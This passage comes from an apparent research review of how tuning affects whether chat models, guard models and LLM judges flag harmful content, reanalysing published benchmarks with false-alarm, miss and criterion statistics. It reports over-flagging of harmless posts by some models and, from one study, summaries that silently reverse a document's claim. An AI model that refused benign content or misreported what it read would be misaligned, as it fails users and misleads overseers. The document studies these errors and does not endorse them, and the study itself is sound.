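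Civil Comments strongly influences these means. Only 8% of its comments are toxic, so each percentage point of false alarms adds 11.5 points to the prediction bias, compared with 1.3 points on HatEval. Without Civil Comments, LLaMA 2-Chat's mean falls from +139% to +16%, GPT-3.5's over-flagging disappears, and OPT-IML becomes by far the most lenient of the four.

The published figures also make it possible to estimate the criterion. F1 for the abusive label, prediction bias and prevalence p together determine both error rates:

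hit rate = F1 × (2 + prediction bias) / 2

false-alarm rate = (1 + prediction bias − hit rate) × p / (1 − p)

The resulting values of c are approximate, because the inputs are averages over three runs and leave out invalid answers.

| | Civil Comments | HASOC-2019 | OLID | HatEval | Mean c | Mean d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5 | 1.12 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 1.50 |
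| OPT-IML | 0.68 | 1.17 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA 2-Chat | −0.48 | 0.41 | 0.09 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.31 |

The two instruction-tuned models still have the stronger bias against flagging. But GPT-3.5, which looked over-sensitive, has a mild bias against flagging on every dataset, and LLaMA 2-Chat has a clear bias toward flagging only on Civil Comments. The oddest result is OPT-IML's on Civil Comments, where it flagged more than twice as many comments as it should have but missed about 63% of the toxic ones. Its false-alarm rate was 15% and its d′ was only 0.70, so its main problem there was poor discrimination between toxic and non-toxic comments.

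Flan-T5's reluctance to flag content is not obviously a defect. Given its d′ on each dataset, accuracy would be highest with a criterion of about 1.5 on Civil Comments, 0.7 on HASOC-2019, 0.5 on OLID and 0.3 on HatEval. The model was somewhat too reluctant on OLID and not reluctant enough on Civil Comments.

The contrast between the groups is weaker on two other datasets, which divide posts into normal, offensive and hateful. On HateXplain, LLaMA 2-Chat and GPT-3.5 used the normal label about 70% less often than they should have, but Flan-T5 also underused it, by 25%. On Davidson-2017, LLaMA 2-Chat and Flan-T5 both overused it by about 4%. Only OPT-IML overused it substantially on both datasets, by 47% and 175% respectively.

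The models differed in prompt as well as in size and family. The researchers chose each model's prompt for the best average F1 on development data. LLaMA 2-Chat answered with a digit and the others with a word, and the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. The results are compatible with RLHF making models stricter, but they would look much the same if OPT-IML were a weak classifier with an unsuitable prompt.

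Other work suggests that these two RLHF models are not the only strict ones. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) found that LLaMA 2-Chat and Mixtral often labeled harmless posts as hateful, and *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-OSS, Mistral and Qwen3 all overstated the severity of posts.

### Telling the model how common abuse is

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether information about label frequencies could correct the bias. One version of the prompt gave percentages from the training set, and another only indicated which labels were more common.

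On Civil Comments, adding one sentence that described the frequencies in words cut LLaMA 2-Chat's prediction bias from +508% to +94%. Its criterion (c) rose from about −0.48 to 0.63, while its sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.20 to 0.99. The change in criterion, 1.1, was larger than the gap of 0.9 between the mean criteria of OPT-IML and LLaMA 2-Chat. Giving the frequencies as percentages had a smaller effect, with a bias of +285% and a c of 0.04.

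With the verbal version, LLaMA 2-Chat's bias averaged −9% over the four datasets. The average is small mostly because positive and negative biases cancelled out. The bias was +94% on Civil Comments, −67% on HASOC-2019, −55% on OLID and −9% on HatEval. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, fell from 65.1 to 63.8. The percentages raised macro F1 to 67.6 but left a mean bias of +82%.

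The other models responded differently. GPT-3.5's mean bias went from +21% to +34% with percentages and to −37% with the verbal version. Telling it which labels it had overused brought the bias to −5%, but this requires labelled examples from the same source. Flan-T5 barely changed. OPT-IML's bias went from −12% to −69% with the true percentages, and was still −64% when the prompt falsely said that 75% of posts were abusive. If OPT-IML had used the number, the false figure should have made it flag many more posts. The added text seems to have disturbed its answers in some other way.

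False percentages in the prompt did influence the RLHF models. When the prompt included the claim that half the posts were abusive, GPT-3.5's mean bias rose to +117% and LLaMA 2-Chat's to +150%. So identical wording is not quite enough for a fair comparison, because the same statement may shift one model's threshold but not another's.

### Models with more and less safety tuning

*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared assistants whose developers had given them either strong or minimal safety tuning, using explicit and implicit hate speech. The strongly tuned models, labeled "censored" in the paper, reached 69.0% strict accuracy, and the minimally tuned models reached 64.1%. The 2025 preprint reported 78.7% for the censored models, so the gap shrank from about 15 points to about 5 in the published version.

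The censored models' higher accuracy is some evidence against the idea that safety tuning makes models worse at recognising hate speech, but it is weak evidence about leniency. On a balanced test set, a model that misses 50% of hateful posts and falsely flags 12% of the others is 69% accurate, and so is a model that misses 12% and falsely flags 50%. The censored models could be more accurate because they miss less hate speech, raise fewer false alarms, or both.

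The study's other main result is more relevant to the criterion. Selvaganapathy and Nasim told the models to adopt political personas, and the uncensored models' labels changed with the persona much more than the censored models' did. Safety tuning might make a threshold harder to move, regardless of where it is set. But the researchers warn against crediting safety tuning alone and recommend attributing the difference to "censorship-as-deployed". An uncensored model is usually a chat model that someone has retrained to stop refusing, and that retraining can affect much besides safety. It is also not a base model, so the comparison does not test most of the effects of assistant tuning.

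Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, asked four chat models whether Chinese social media posts about the war in Ukraine were pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. All four models labelled most of the posts neutral, although experts considered most of them pro-Russian. Llama 2 used the neutral label most, followed by Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon. The models had ranked in the same order in an earlier test of how often they refused prompts that invited stereotypes.

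With four models, two rankings would match perfectly by chance about 4% of the time. The models differed widely in refusals but only slightly in labelling. Falcon readily completed offensive stereotypes and still labelled most posts neutral, so guardrails probably explain only a small part of the disagreement with the experts. The expert labels also began as corrections to GPT-3.5's labels, and a pro-Russian post is not necessarily harmful. The study weakly supports a link between caution in conversation and reluctance to apply a charged label.

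### The same models before and after tuning

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the design needed to answer the question. It tested three base models and their official tuned versions on judging whether a chatbot's response was harmful. One of its datasets, BeaverTails, consists of responses that human annotators checked against 14 categories of harm, and about 57% of them are harmful. The miss rates and AUCs below follow directly from the published results, while the false-alarm rates and values of c are estimates from precision, recall and prevalence.

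| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | c | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 9% | 77% | −1.0 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 35% | 20% | 0.2 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 6% | 87% | −1.3 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 77% | 2% | 1.4 | 0.81 |
| Granite 3.3 8B, base | 45% | about 20% | about 0.4 | 0.78 |
| Granite 3.3 8B, tuned | 29% | 10% | 0.4 | 0.88 |

Tuned Mistral is a clear case of reluctance: its AUC was 0.81, yet it flagged fewer than a quarter of the harmful responses.

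It is less clear that tuning caused the reluctance to flag. Base Mistral flagged about 91% of all items and base Llama about 85%, and their AUCs were not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Both models mostly answered "yes" whatever the text, so their low miss rates do not show that they were good at finding harm, and their criteria should not be read as meaningful thresholds that tuning then raised.

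Granite offers the best comparison because its base version could already do the task. On BeaverTails, tuning cut its miss rate from 45% to 29% while its criterion (c) hardly changed, so the improvement came from better discrimination. Its criterion also stayed nearly the same on SafeRLHF, another set of chatbot responses. But on responses to XSTest, a set of prompts designed to test for needless refusals, c rose from about −0.6 to 0.8, meaning that the tuned model flagged responses less readily. Its miss rate rose from 11% to 23%, while the share of its flags that were correct rose from 30% to 95%.

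Azmat and colleagues optimised the prompts for each kind of model, so the prompts changed along with the models. The base models got a one-sentence instruction, and some also got worked examples in a separate test. The tuned models got a role as a "safety agent", a definition of the risk and an instruction to answer in one word. This approach is sensible for measuring the best performance, but it means the shifts in c can't be attributed to tuning alone.

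Both prompts asked whether the response was "universally harmful", which is a high bar if read literally, so a tuned model that follows wording more closely might flag fewer responses. Flagging a response also always required answering "yes", so a tendency to answer "no", like the one Braun found in tuned models, could explain some of the apparent reluctance to flag.

Azmat and colleagues' tuned models all had higher AUCs on BeaverTails than their base versions. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a result in the opposite direction in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a separate, simple classifier on a model's internal representations of 10,000 Civil Comments items, rather than asking the model for labels. Toxic and harmless comments overlapped by 12.3% in the representations from a base Qwen model and by 18.7% in those from a tuned one.

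Sahoo and colleagues found that a simple classifier separated the tuned model's representations less well than the base model's, and they attribute this to tuning. But the base model had 0.6 billion parameters and the tuned one had 4 billion, so size could also explain the difference. The tuned model's own answers may not be worse even if its representations are harder to separate. If the effect is real, it is a change in sensitivity rather than in the threshold.

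### Quality scores that cluster near 8

Judges often give scores instead of labels, and the comparison for scores is cleaner. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 before and after tuning, with the same prompt for both versions. The models used a scale from 0 to 9 to score translations in seven language pairs and grammar corrections in three datasets. The researchers averaged ten sampled scores for each item.

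The base models' scores varied widely, while the tuned models' scores clustered near 8. Sato and colleagues measured the clustering with kurtosis, which is about 0 for a bell curve and higher when most values sit in a narrow peak with a few far away. For English-to-German translations, the kurtosis of Gemma's scores rose from 0.3 before tuning to 128 after, compared with 1.5 for the human scores.

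Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons on grammar corrections but in only 15 of 28 on translations. The clustering was weaker for translations from Nepali and Sinhala, and Sato and colleagues suggest this is because these languages are rarer in the tuning data. Scores also clustered in many languages when the models rated how difficult a word was. A high score is not praise in that task, so a habit of repeating certain numbers probably accounts for some of the clustering.

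Whether a score near 8 is lenient depends on the translations. If human raters also gave most of them an 8, the judge would be accurate on average. The study relies on kurtosis and correlation with human scores, which do not show whether the judge is lenient. Adding two points to every score would change neither statistic, provided that no score hit the top of the scale.

Score distributions provide some indirect evidence of leniency. Human score distributions differed between language pairs, while the tuned models' distributions had very similar shapes. If people gave clearly lower scores for some of those pairs, a judge that kept scoring near 8 was too generous there. A direct test would compare average human and model scores separately for good and bad translations.

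Tuning still usually made the scores more informative. Correlation with human scores rose in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons and 8 of the 12 on grammar. Mistral's correlation on Romanian-to-English translations rose from 0.30 to 0.66, but Gemma's on English-to-German fell from 0.33 to 0.08, as one would expect when almost every translation gets the same score. Across models and datasets, stronger clustering was associated with lower correlation, with a coefficient of −0.60. So tuning seems to make judges follow the scoring instructions better but use less of the scale, and these effects partly offset each other.

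Changing the scale sometimes reduced the clustering. On English-to-German translations, a scale of 1 to 5 cut Mistral's kurtosis from 53 to 12 and Gemma's from 128 to 72. But the scale that gave the best agreement with human raters varied between models and tasks, and Sato and colleagues call the method a heuristic.

### Removing safety data from training

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B using Tulu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. They ran instruction tuning and preference tuning with and without the recipe's safety data.

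The study mainly measured whether a model accurately reports what a document says. It used 940 pairs of documents, written to be identical except for the central claim. One version contained a claim the model would normally accept, and the other contained one it would normally reject, such as health misinformation. The faithfulness gap is the share of accurate summaries for the first version minus the share for the second. A gap of zero means the model reports claims equally well whether or not they conflict with its training.

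Removing the safety data reduced the gap from 9.7 to 8.7 percentage points after instruction tuning and from 21.8 to 20.2 after preference tuning, so safety data explained little of the overall gap. It mattered more on safety-related topics, where removing it improved faithfulness by 2.2 points after instruction tuning and 7.5 after preference tuning. On factual and mathematical topics, removing it made faithfulness slightly worse, which partly offset the improvement in the overall figure.

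Preference tuning widened the gap by about 12 points with or without safety data. However, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points when Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the preference pairs to favor faithful summaries of objectionable documents and repeated only the preference-tuning stage. They caution that their results do not separate the effect of the DPO algorithm from the effect of the preference data.

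The study also includes a labelling task that does not concern harm. The models had to choose one of three labels for how a document related to a claim, and could not hedge. Averaged over 19 open-weight checkpoints, the gap was 33.0 points on safety-related topics, 13.2 on factual and mathematical topics, and 0.8 on subjective topics. The retraining results concern summaries, so they do not show how much of the 33-point gap comes from safety data.

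When summarising documents on safety-related topics, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model reversed the document's claim without saying so in 6.2% of summaries after instruction tuning and in 46.9% after preference tuning. This kind of error could make a classifier lenient. If a post says that a vaccine is deadly and the model reads it as saying that the vaccine is safe, a misinformation filter that relies on that reading would pass the post. The model might not make the same mistake when asked directly whether the post is harmful. It may recognise the misinformation and reverse the claim for that reason.

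### Why base models are hard to test

The before-and-after studies are all hard to interpret because base models often do not follow instructions. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that their base models may look unbiased only because they scored more or less at random. If a base model ignored the translation and gave ten random scores from 0 to 9, the average would usually be near 4.5, and the model would look much stricter than a tuned model that gives the translation an 8.

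A common remedy is to put a few solved examples in the prompt, but the examples can also move the threshold. Azmat and colleagues tried this with four examples and also changed the labels from "yes" and "no" to "positive" and "negative". On BeaverTails, base Mistral's miss rate rose from 6% to 32% and base Granite's fell from 45% to 13%. Tuning therefore lowered Granite's miss rate relative to the base model with the first prompt, but raised it relative to the base model with the second. The AUCs of both base models also fell, so the examples did not make them better at the task.

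Base models may also fail to reach a decision. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned Qwen3.5 models on choices between attending to a person or animal at little risk and saving an object that was about to be damaged. The base models already favored the person or animal, and among clear decisions, tuning did not reliably reduce this preference. However, the base models more often left the choice unresolved. Counting those answers as failures to protect the person or animal could have wrongly suggested that tuning created the preference. In moderation, counting a base model's unclear answers as "not flagged" would instead make the base model look too lenient, and could hide a real increase in leniency after tuning.

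Comparing the probabilities that models assign to existing text avoids some of these problems. Zahraei and colleagues measured whether each Olmo 3 checkpoint assigned higher probability to faithful or unfaithful summaries from a fixed set, so the base model did not have to write anything. On safety-related topics, the base model favoured the faithful summaries more often than the final model did, and the rate dipped markedly after preference tuning. A classifier can be tested similarly by comparing the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as the next word. The base model must still treat the prompt as a question about safety, so Laubrock's minimum for the total probability on the answer words is useful.

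For part of the analysis, researchers can also leave out the base model and compare the instruction-tuned checkpoint with the checkpoint after preference tuning. Both can answer questions, so this is a much fairer test of whether preference tuning makes a model lenient than a comparison with the base model, though it doesn't measure the effect of instruction tuning.

### An experiment that would isolate the cause

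None of these studies measures how the threshold for labelling content as harmful changes at every stage of one training process. Doing so would require giving the same items to the base model and to the checkpoints after instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, using a model family with public checkpoints, such as Olmo 3.

The items should include harmful content, personal data and wrong answers, with an equal number of faultless items for each. Some should be obvious and others ambiguous. Every checkpoint would get the same plain-text prompts, which would ask each question both ways and vary the order of the options. The researchers would record the label probabilities, calculate AUC, d′ and c for each kind of fault, then repeat the test on the tuned checkpoints with the chat template.

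The test set would not need to be very large. With 1,000 faults and 1,000 faultless items, and error rates of about 16%, the standard error of c is about 0.03. A shift of 0.2 between two checkpoints would be at least four times the standard error of the difference. The choice of prompt would be a larger source of uncertainty, because one sentence moved LLaMA 2-Chat's c by 1.1. Testing 20 wordings on 2,000 items would therefore be better than testing one wording on 40,000.

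After finding the training stage at which the threshold moves, researchers could retrain the model with one ingredient changed at a time, as Zahraei and colleagues did. One version could omit the safety data. Another could raise the share of abusive examples in the classification tasks from, say, 10% to 50%, keeping the total number of examples the same. A third could replace preferences based on strong and weak models with human preferences. Each version would need several training runs.

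If c rose by 0.5 during ordinary instruction tuning, for both wordings of the question, but stayed flat when half the classification examples were abusive, that would be good evidence that lopsided labels had made the model lenient. If c rose equally in both training runs, the lopsided labels would not be the cause, and researchers could test the other ingredients of the tuning.

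## Moderation benchmarks: which errors chat models and guard models make

Moderation benchmarks can show whether a chat model misses harmful content and, if they report both misses and false alarms, whether a high threshold for flagging explains the misses. Some chat models flag almost everything, others pass most harmful content, and several recent ones have a nearly neutral threshold when the prompt contains a full policy. Guard models often miss more harmful content than chat models do, partly because their policies leave out harms that the benchmarks count.

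### Opposite errors under one prompt

Hu built Safety-Flag from seven existing benchmarks, taking about 200 items from each, roughly half of them harmful. BeaverTails supplies prompts and chatbot responses, XSTest includes both unsafe prompts and safe ones that sound dangerous, Ethics describes everyday actions that are right or wrong, and WildGuard includes prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Aegis covers a wide range of unsafe requests, ToxiChat contains offensive dialogue, and ToxiGen contains statements about social groups, many of them hostile but without slurs. Every chat model received the same instruction to choose (A), flag, or (B), do not flag.

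The table gives average error rates over the seven benchmarks, with d′ and c calculated from them:

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 21% | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 1.7 | 0.2 |
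| gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6% | 25% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 1.2 | 0.7 |

All nine models are tuned, yet their criteria span almost two units. Tuning does not shift every model's threshold in the same direction. OpenAI's two models are mildly lenient and OLMo is strongly lenient, while Llama flags nearly everything. Llama's low miss rate shows little skill, since its d′ of 0.4 means it could barely tell the two kinds of item apart.

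Evaluations that look mainly at misses can hide differences in false alarms. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which tested 14 guard models on 79,331 samples, argues that recall (the hit rate) is the critical measure for safety. By that measure, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would score equally on Safety-Flag, although Llama raised false alarms three times as often.

The values of d′ and c are approximate because they are based on an average over seven benchmarks with very different results. On ToxiGen, OLMo missed 72% of harmful statements and flagged only 1% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of about 1.5, so it was clearly reluctant to flag. On BeaverTails, it flagged 7% of harmless responses and 6% of harmful ones. Its d′ there was about zero, meaning it had no measurable ability to detect harm with this prompt. On Aegis, it leaned slightly toward flagging,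 with 41% false alarms and 21% misses. The overall miss rate of 54% therefore reflects both reluctance to flag and inability to detect harm.

*Don't Go To Extremes* reported false alarms over implicit hate speech in 2024 and traced them to excessive sensitivity to certain groups and topics. In Hu's ToxiGen results, only some models are still this oversensitive. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 94% of the harmless statements and Mistral-7B 61%, including one about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. But Qwen2.5-7B flagged only 12%, and OLMo failed to flag a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools.

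### A preference for one letter

In Hu's main test, flagging always meant answering (A). To see how much this mattered, Hu exchanged the two letters for four models on three of the benchmarks. In four of the 12 cases the direction of error reversed, all of them for Gemma and OLMo:

| | False alarms / misses when (A) flags | False alarms / misses when (B) flags | Change in c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
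| OLMo on Ethics | 3% / 80% | 73% / 2% | 1.4 to −1.3 |
| OLMo on WildGuard | 5% / 33% | 31% / 9% | 0.6 to −0.4 |
| Gemma on Ethics | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% | −0.5 to 0.8 |
| Gemma on WildGuard | 25% / 12% | 6% / 30% | −0.3 to 0.5 |

OLMo tended to pick (B) and Gemma (A), whatever the letter meant. Averaging the two versions of the question brings OLMo's c on Ethics to almost exactly zero, so a preference for (B) accounts for all of its apparent leniency there. On XSTest, swapping the letters instead made OLMo slightly more lenient, with misses rising from 16% to 25%.

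Hu did not swap the letters on BeaverTails, ToxiChat or ToxiGen, where OLMo missed between 66% and 94% of harmful items, so it is unclear how much of OLMo's overall miss rate comes from the letter. The prompt also accounts for part of the strictness of Llama, the most extreme model in the table. Llama stayed strict under both versions, but swapping the letters cut its false alarms on XSTest from 97% to 33%, and rewording the policy alone cut them to 49%.

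Hu also found that all six open chat models in the main comparison were overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed no labels. A model with lower calibration error can still be more lenient. Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo had the lowest calibration error and the highest miss rate.

### Guard models with narrow policies

Hu gave four guard models the same items, apart from Ethics, whose moral judgments fall outside what the guards are meant to detect:

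| Guard model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50.2% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 34.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% | 1.9 | 0.0 |

The six open chat models averaged 33% false alarms and 18% misses on these benchmarks. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage, since their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names.

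A narrow policy could explain why ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 appear permissive. *AprielGuard* (2025) lists four kinds of harm that ShieldGemma targets: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. BeaverTails has 14 categories. If a harmful response falls outside ShieldGemma's four and the guard doesn't flag it, the benchmark counts a miss even though the guard followed its policy.

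Suppose half of the harmful items lie outside a guard's policy. The guard catches 95% of the harmful items that the policy covers and flags everything else at its false-alarm rate of 4%. Overall, it misses about half of the harmful items and has a c of about 0.9, but its c is only about 0.05 on the harms that the policy covers. The guard has no real bias against flagging, but the overall error rates alone would not show this.

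ShieldGemma's overall rates are almost identical to those in the example, but a guard with a genuinely high threshold could also produce them. Hu reports that ShieldGemma missed most of the BeaverTails harms, which favours the policy explanation. A breakdown by category would show which explanation is correct.

Category definitions can cause errors even when the policy nominally covers a harm. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) compared Llama Guard 3 with smaller classifiers on seven categories. The stronger models scored F1 between 0.63 and 0.78 on physical harm and sexual content, but every model scored around 0.40 on sensitive information and lower on some other categories. Because models of very different sizes did poorly on the same categories, the study suggests the category definitions are the likely cause. F1 does not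 show whether the errors in these categories were misses or false alarms.

A guard's errors can also change direction between tests. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, found that ShieldGemma caught most unsafe content and often flagged safe content, the reverse of Hu's result. The 2B and 9B versions of ShieldGemma had identical scores throughout, which would be very unlikely if they were judging each item. They may have flagged nearly everything, perhaps because of how the test presented the items or read the output.

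### Can a guard follow someone else's policy?

Putting the right policy in the prompt should fix the problem if policy mismatch is its only cause. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested this on posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled each post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. The team then compared Llama Guard 4 with Llama 4 Scout, the chat model they treat as its base.

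On 1,000 random posts, Llama Guard 4 missed 58% of the unsafe ones when it used its own policy and 50% when the prompt contained Bluesky's, compared with 17% for Llama 4. The guard also flagged more of the harmless posts, about 11% with its own policy and 6% with Bluesky's, compared with 5% for Llama 4. Because it made more errors of both kinds, the guard was worse at telling unsafe posts from harmless ones, and a high threshold for flagging cannot be the main reason it missed so many. Meta trained the guard on conversations with chatbots, which differ from social media posts with images.

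Mistral's Shieldstral, a guard model designed to accept any policy, made the opposite error. Among random posts, it missed only 4% of the unsafe ones but flagged about a third of the harmless ones. On another company's benchmark, however, it leaned toward leniency.

That benchmark comes from Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, a report by the AI company Reflection on its own guard model. It contains 3,195 user requests and 4,338 chatbot responses, and every model except Qwen3Guard received Reflection's policy, which has 14 categories. The report gives F1 and false alarms, from which the miss rates follow:

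| | Requests: false alarms / misses | c | Responses: false alarms / misses | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Chat models** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 9% / 13% | 0.1 | 13% / 6% | −0.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 11% / 12% | 0.0 | 11% / 8% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8% / 18% | 0.2 | 12% / 10% | −0.1 |
| **Guard models** | | | | |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 5% / 35% | 0.6 | 10% / 32% | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 5% / 37% | 0.6 | 9% / 39% | 0.5 |
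| Shieldstral 3B | 17% / 30% | 0.2 | 4% / 37% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 29% / 14% | −0.3 | 6% / 29% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 6% / 50% | 0.8 | 2% / 50% | 1.1 |

The three chat models, all released in 2026, have no appreciable bias. The guards mostly lean toward leniency and discriminate less well, with d′ between about 1.5 and 2.1, versus 2.4 to 2.7 for the chat models. This is the opposite of what we would expect if general assistant training made models lenient and specialised safety training corrected it. Size is part of the explanation, since most of the guards are much smaller. The exception is GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, which has more parameters than Qwen3.8 but uses fewer per token.

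The results for responses need some caution because a panel of three LLM judges supplied the labels. If the judges pass certain harmful responses, the benchmark counts them as harmless, and a chat model that misses the same responses would look neutral. The request labels come from a separate sorting of the prompts into four levels, from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, and the chat models look nearly neutral on requests too.

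Qwen3Guard's two rows come from the same model, which outputs "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". "Controversial" counts as a flag in the strict row but not in the loose one. The evaluator makes this choice, and it changes c on requests by about 1.1, which is more than the difference between any two of the other models in the table.

### Real comments and posts

Most items in these benchmarks are prompts, chatbot responses or statements written for research. *Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025) instead used 5,080 real YouTube comments in English, Arabic and Indonesian. Two annotators judged 26% of them harmful. The models had to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for not harmful, which at least avoids any bias toward the words "yes" or "no".

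| | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 3.8% | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.875 | 9.5% | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.92 | 0.72 | 2.2% | 2.6 | 0.7 |

The three models were about equally good at telling harmful comments from harmless ones, so they differed mainly in their thresholds for flagging. Claude's 28% miss rate is a fairly clear example of reluctance to flag comments. With 26% of comments harmful and a d′ of 2.6, accuracy would be highest at a threshold (c) of about 0.4. Moving Claude's threshold there would have cut its misses to about 19% and roughly doubled its false alarms to 4.5%. GPT-4.1 was already close to its own best threshold, while Gemini's threshold was too low.

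Claude may have interpreted the task more narrowly than Gemini, which could explain part of the difference. The annotators counted bullying, sustained harassment, severe personal insults and death-related threats as harmful. The prompt did not include this definition and asked about "cyberbullying, harassment, or harmful language", which could cover an ordinary rude remark. Manual review found that all three models had trouble with sarcasm, coded insults and slang that mixes languages.

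The Bluesky study tests more recent models and, unusually, uses three samples with very different shares of unsafe posts. One is random, one contains posts that Bluesky had not labelled but that closely resembled posts it had labelled as harmful, and one contains posts that Bluesky had labelled. Majumdar and colleagues report precision and recall with the full policy in the prompt. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from those figures and the share of unsafe posts in each sample.

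| Sample | Unsafe posts | Gemini 3.5: false alarms / misses | c | GPT-5.6: false alarms / misses | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random posts | 2.7% | 1.5% / 33% | 0.9 | 3.6% / 42% | 0.8 |
| Posts similar to labelled ones | 34.6% | 12% / 13% | 0.0 | 18% / 14% | −0.1 |
| Posts that Bluesky had labelled | 83.7% | 68% / 3% | −1.2 | 75% / 2% | −1.4 |

Each model appears biased against flagging posts in the first sample, neutral in the second and strongly biased toward flagging in the third, although the model and the prompt stayed the same. Nothing suggests that the threshold moved. c can change even when the threshold is fixed, because it is measured from the midpoint between harmful and harmless items, which differs from sample to sample. Harmless posts in a random sample are mostly clearly harmless, such as holiday photographs and football scores. In the third sample, the posts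 counted as harmless are ones that Bluesky's system had labelled and the researchers then cleared, so nearly all of them are borderline.

c is therefore useful for comparing two models, or two versions of one model, on the same items, but harder to interpret across benchmarks. A positive c on one benchmark and a negative c on another may only mean that the second has harder harmless items. This could also explain why Shieldstral makes opposite errors on the Bluesky posts and Reflection's benchmark.

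Both models missed a third or more of the unsafe posts in the random sample, which is the closest to real moderation. The sample contained only about 25 unsafe posts, so a single post changes the miss rate by about four points. The chat models were still fairly strict compared with Bluesky's deployed system, which combines automated labels with human moderators. That system missed 88% of the same unsafe posts and raised no false alarms.

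Gemma 4 can apparently recognise many of the posts it misses. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the written policy with ten typical examples of each kind of violation and ten safe posts, its miss rate on random posts fell from 33% to 8%, while its false-alarm rate rose from about 3% to 5%. GPT-5.6's miss rate fell from 42% to 12%. Gemini 3.5's stayed at 33%, so its misses may be harder to fix.

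The policy text also affected how strict the models were. When the prompt contained only the names and definitions of the labels, the models flagged far more random posts than the researchers did, which doesn't fit well with the idea that assistants are naturally permissive. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and improved F1, though rules about what not to flag caused some of the later misses.

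A model can also miss harmful content simply because its input lacks the evidence. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) found that Gemini missed 66% of harmful videos when it was given only the accompanying text, 48% when given still frames and 42% when given the video itself. Precision also rose, from 0.49 with text alone to 0.68 with frames and 0.59 with video, which suggests that the text lacked the evidence. But from text alone, GPT-4o-mini missed 87% of the harmful videos, while XLM-R, a conventional classifier trained on labelled examples, missed 51%. GPT-4o-mini's precision was only moderately higher, at 0.54 compared with 0.43, so a higher threshold for flagging videos probably contributed to its misses too.

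### Several harms at once, and rules that permit harm

A yes/no benchmark gives full credit to a model that detects one violation in a post and misses three others. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more than 20 models could name every violation in 1,400 passages, most of which broke several rules at once.

Most of the models correctly passed more than 93% of the harmless passages, but even the best of them failed to list all the violations in the harmful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.79 when every label counted equally and 0.54 when every category counted equally, because it did well on common categories such as insults (575 examples) and poorly on rare ones such as drug abuse (34). Omitting violations is a kind of leniency. A platform that deletes any post with at least one violation doesn't need the full list, but omissions could matter a lot to one that sends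 threats to the police and insults to a volunteer moderator.

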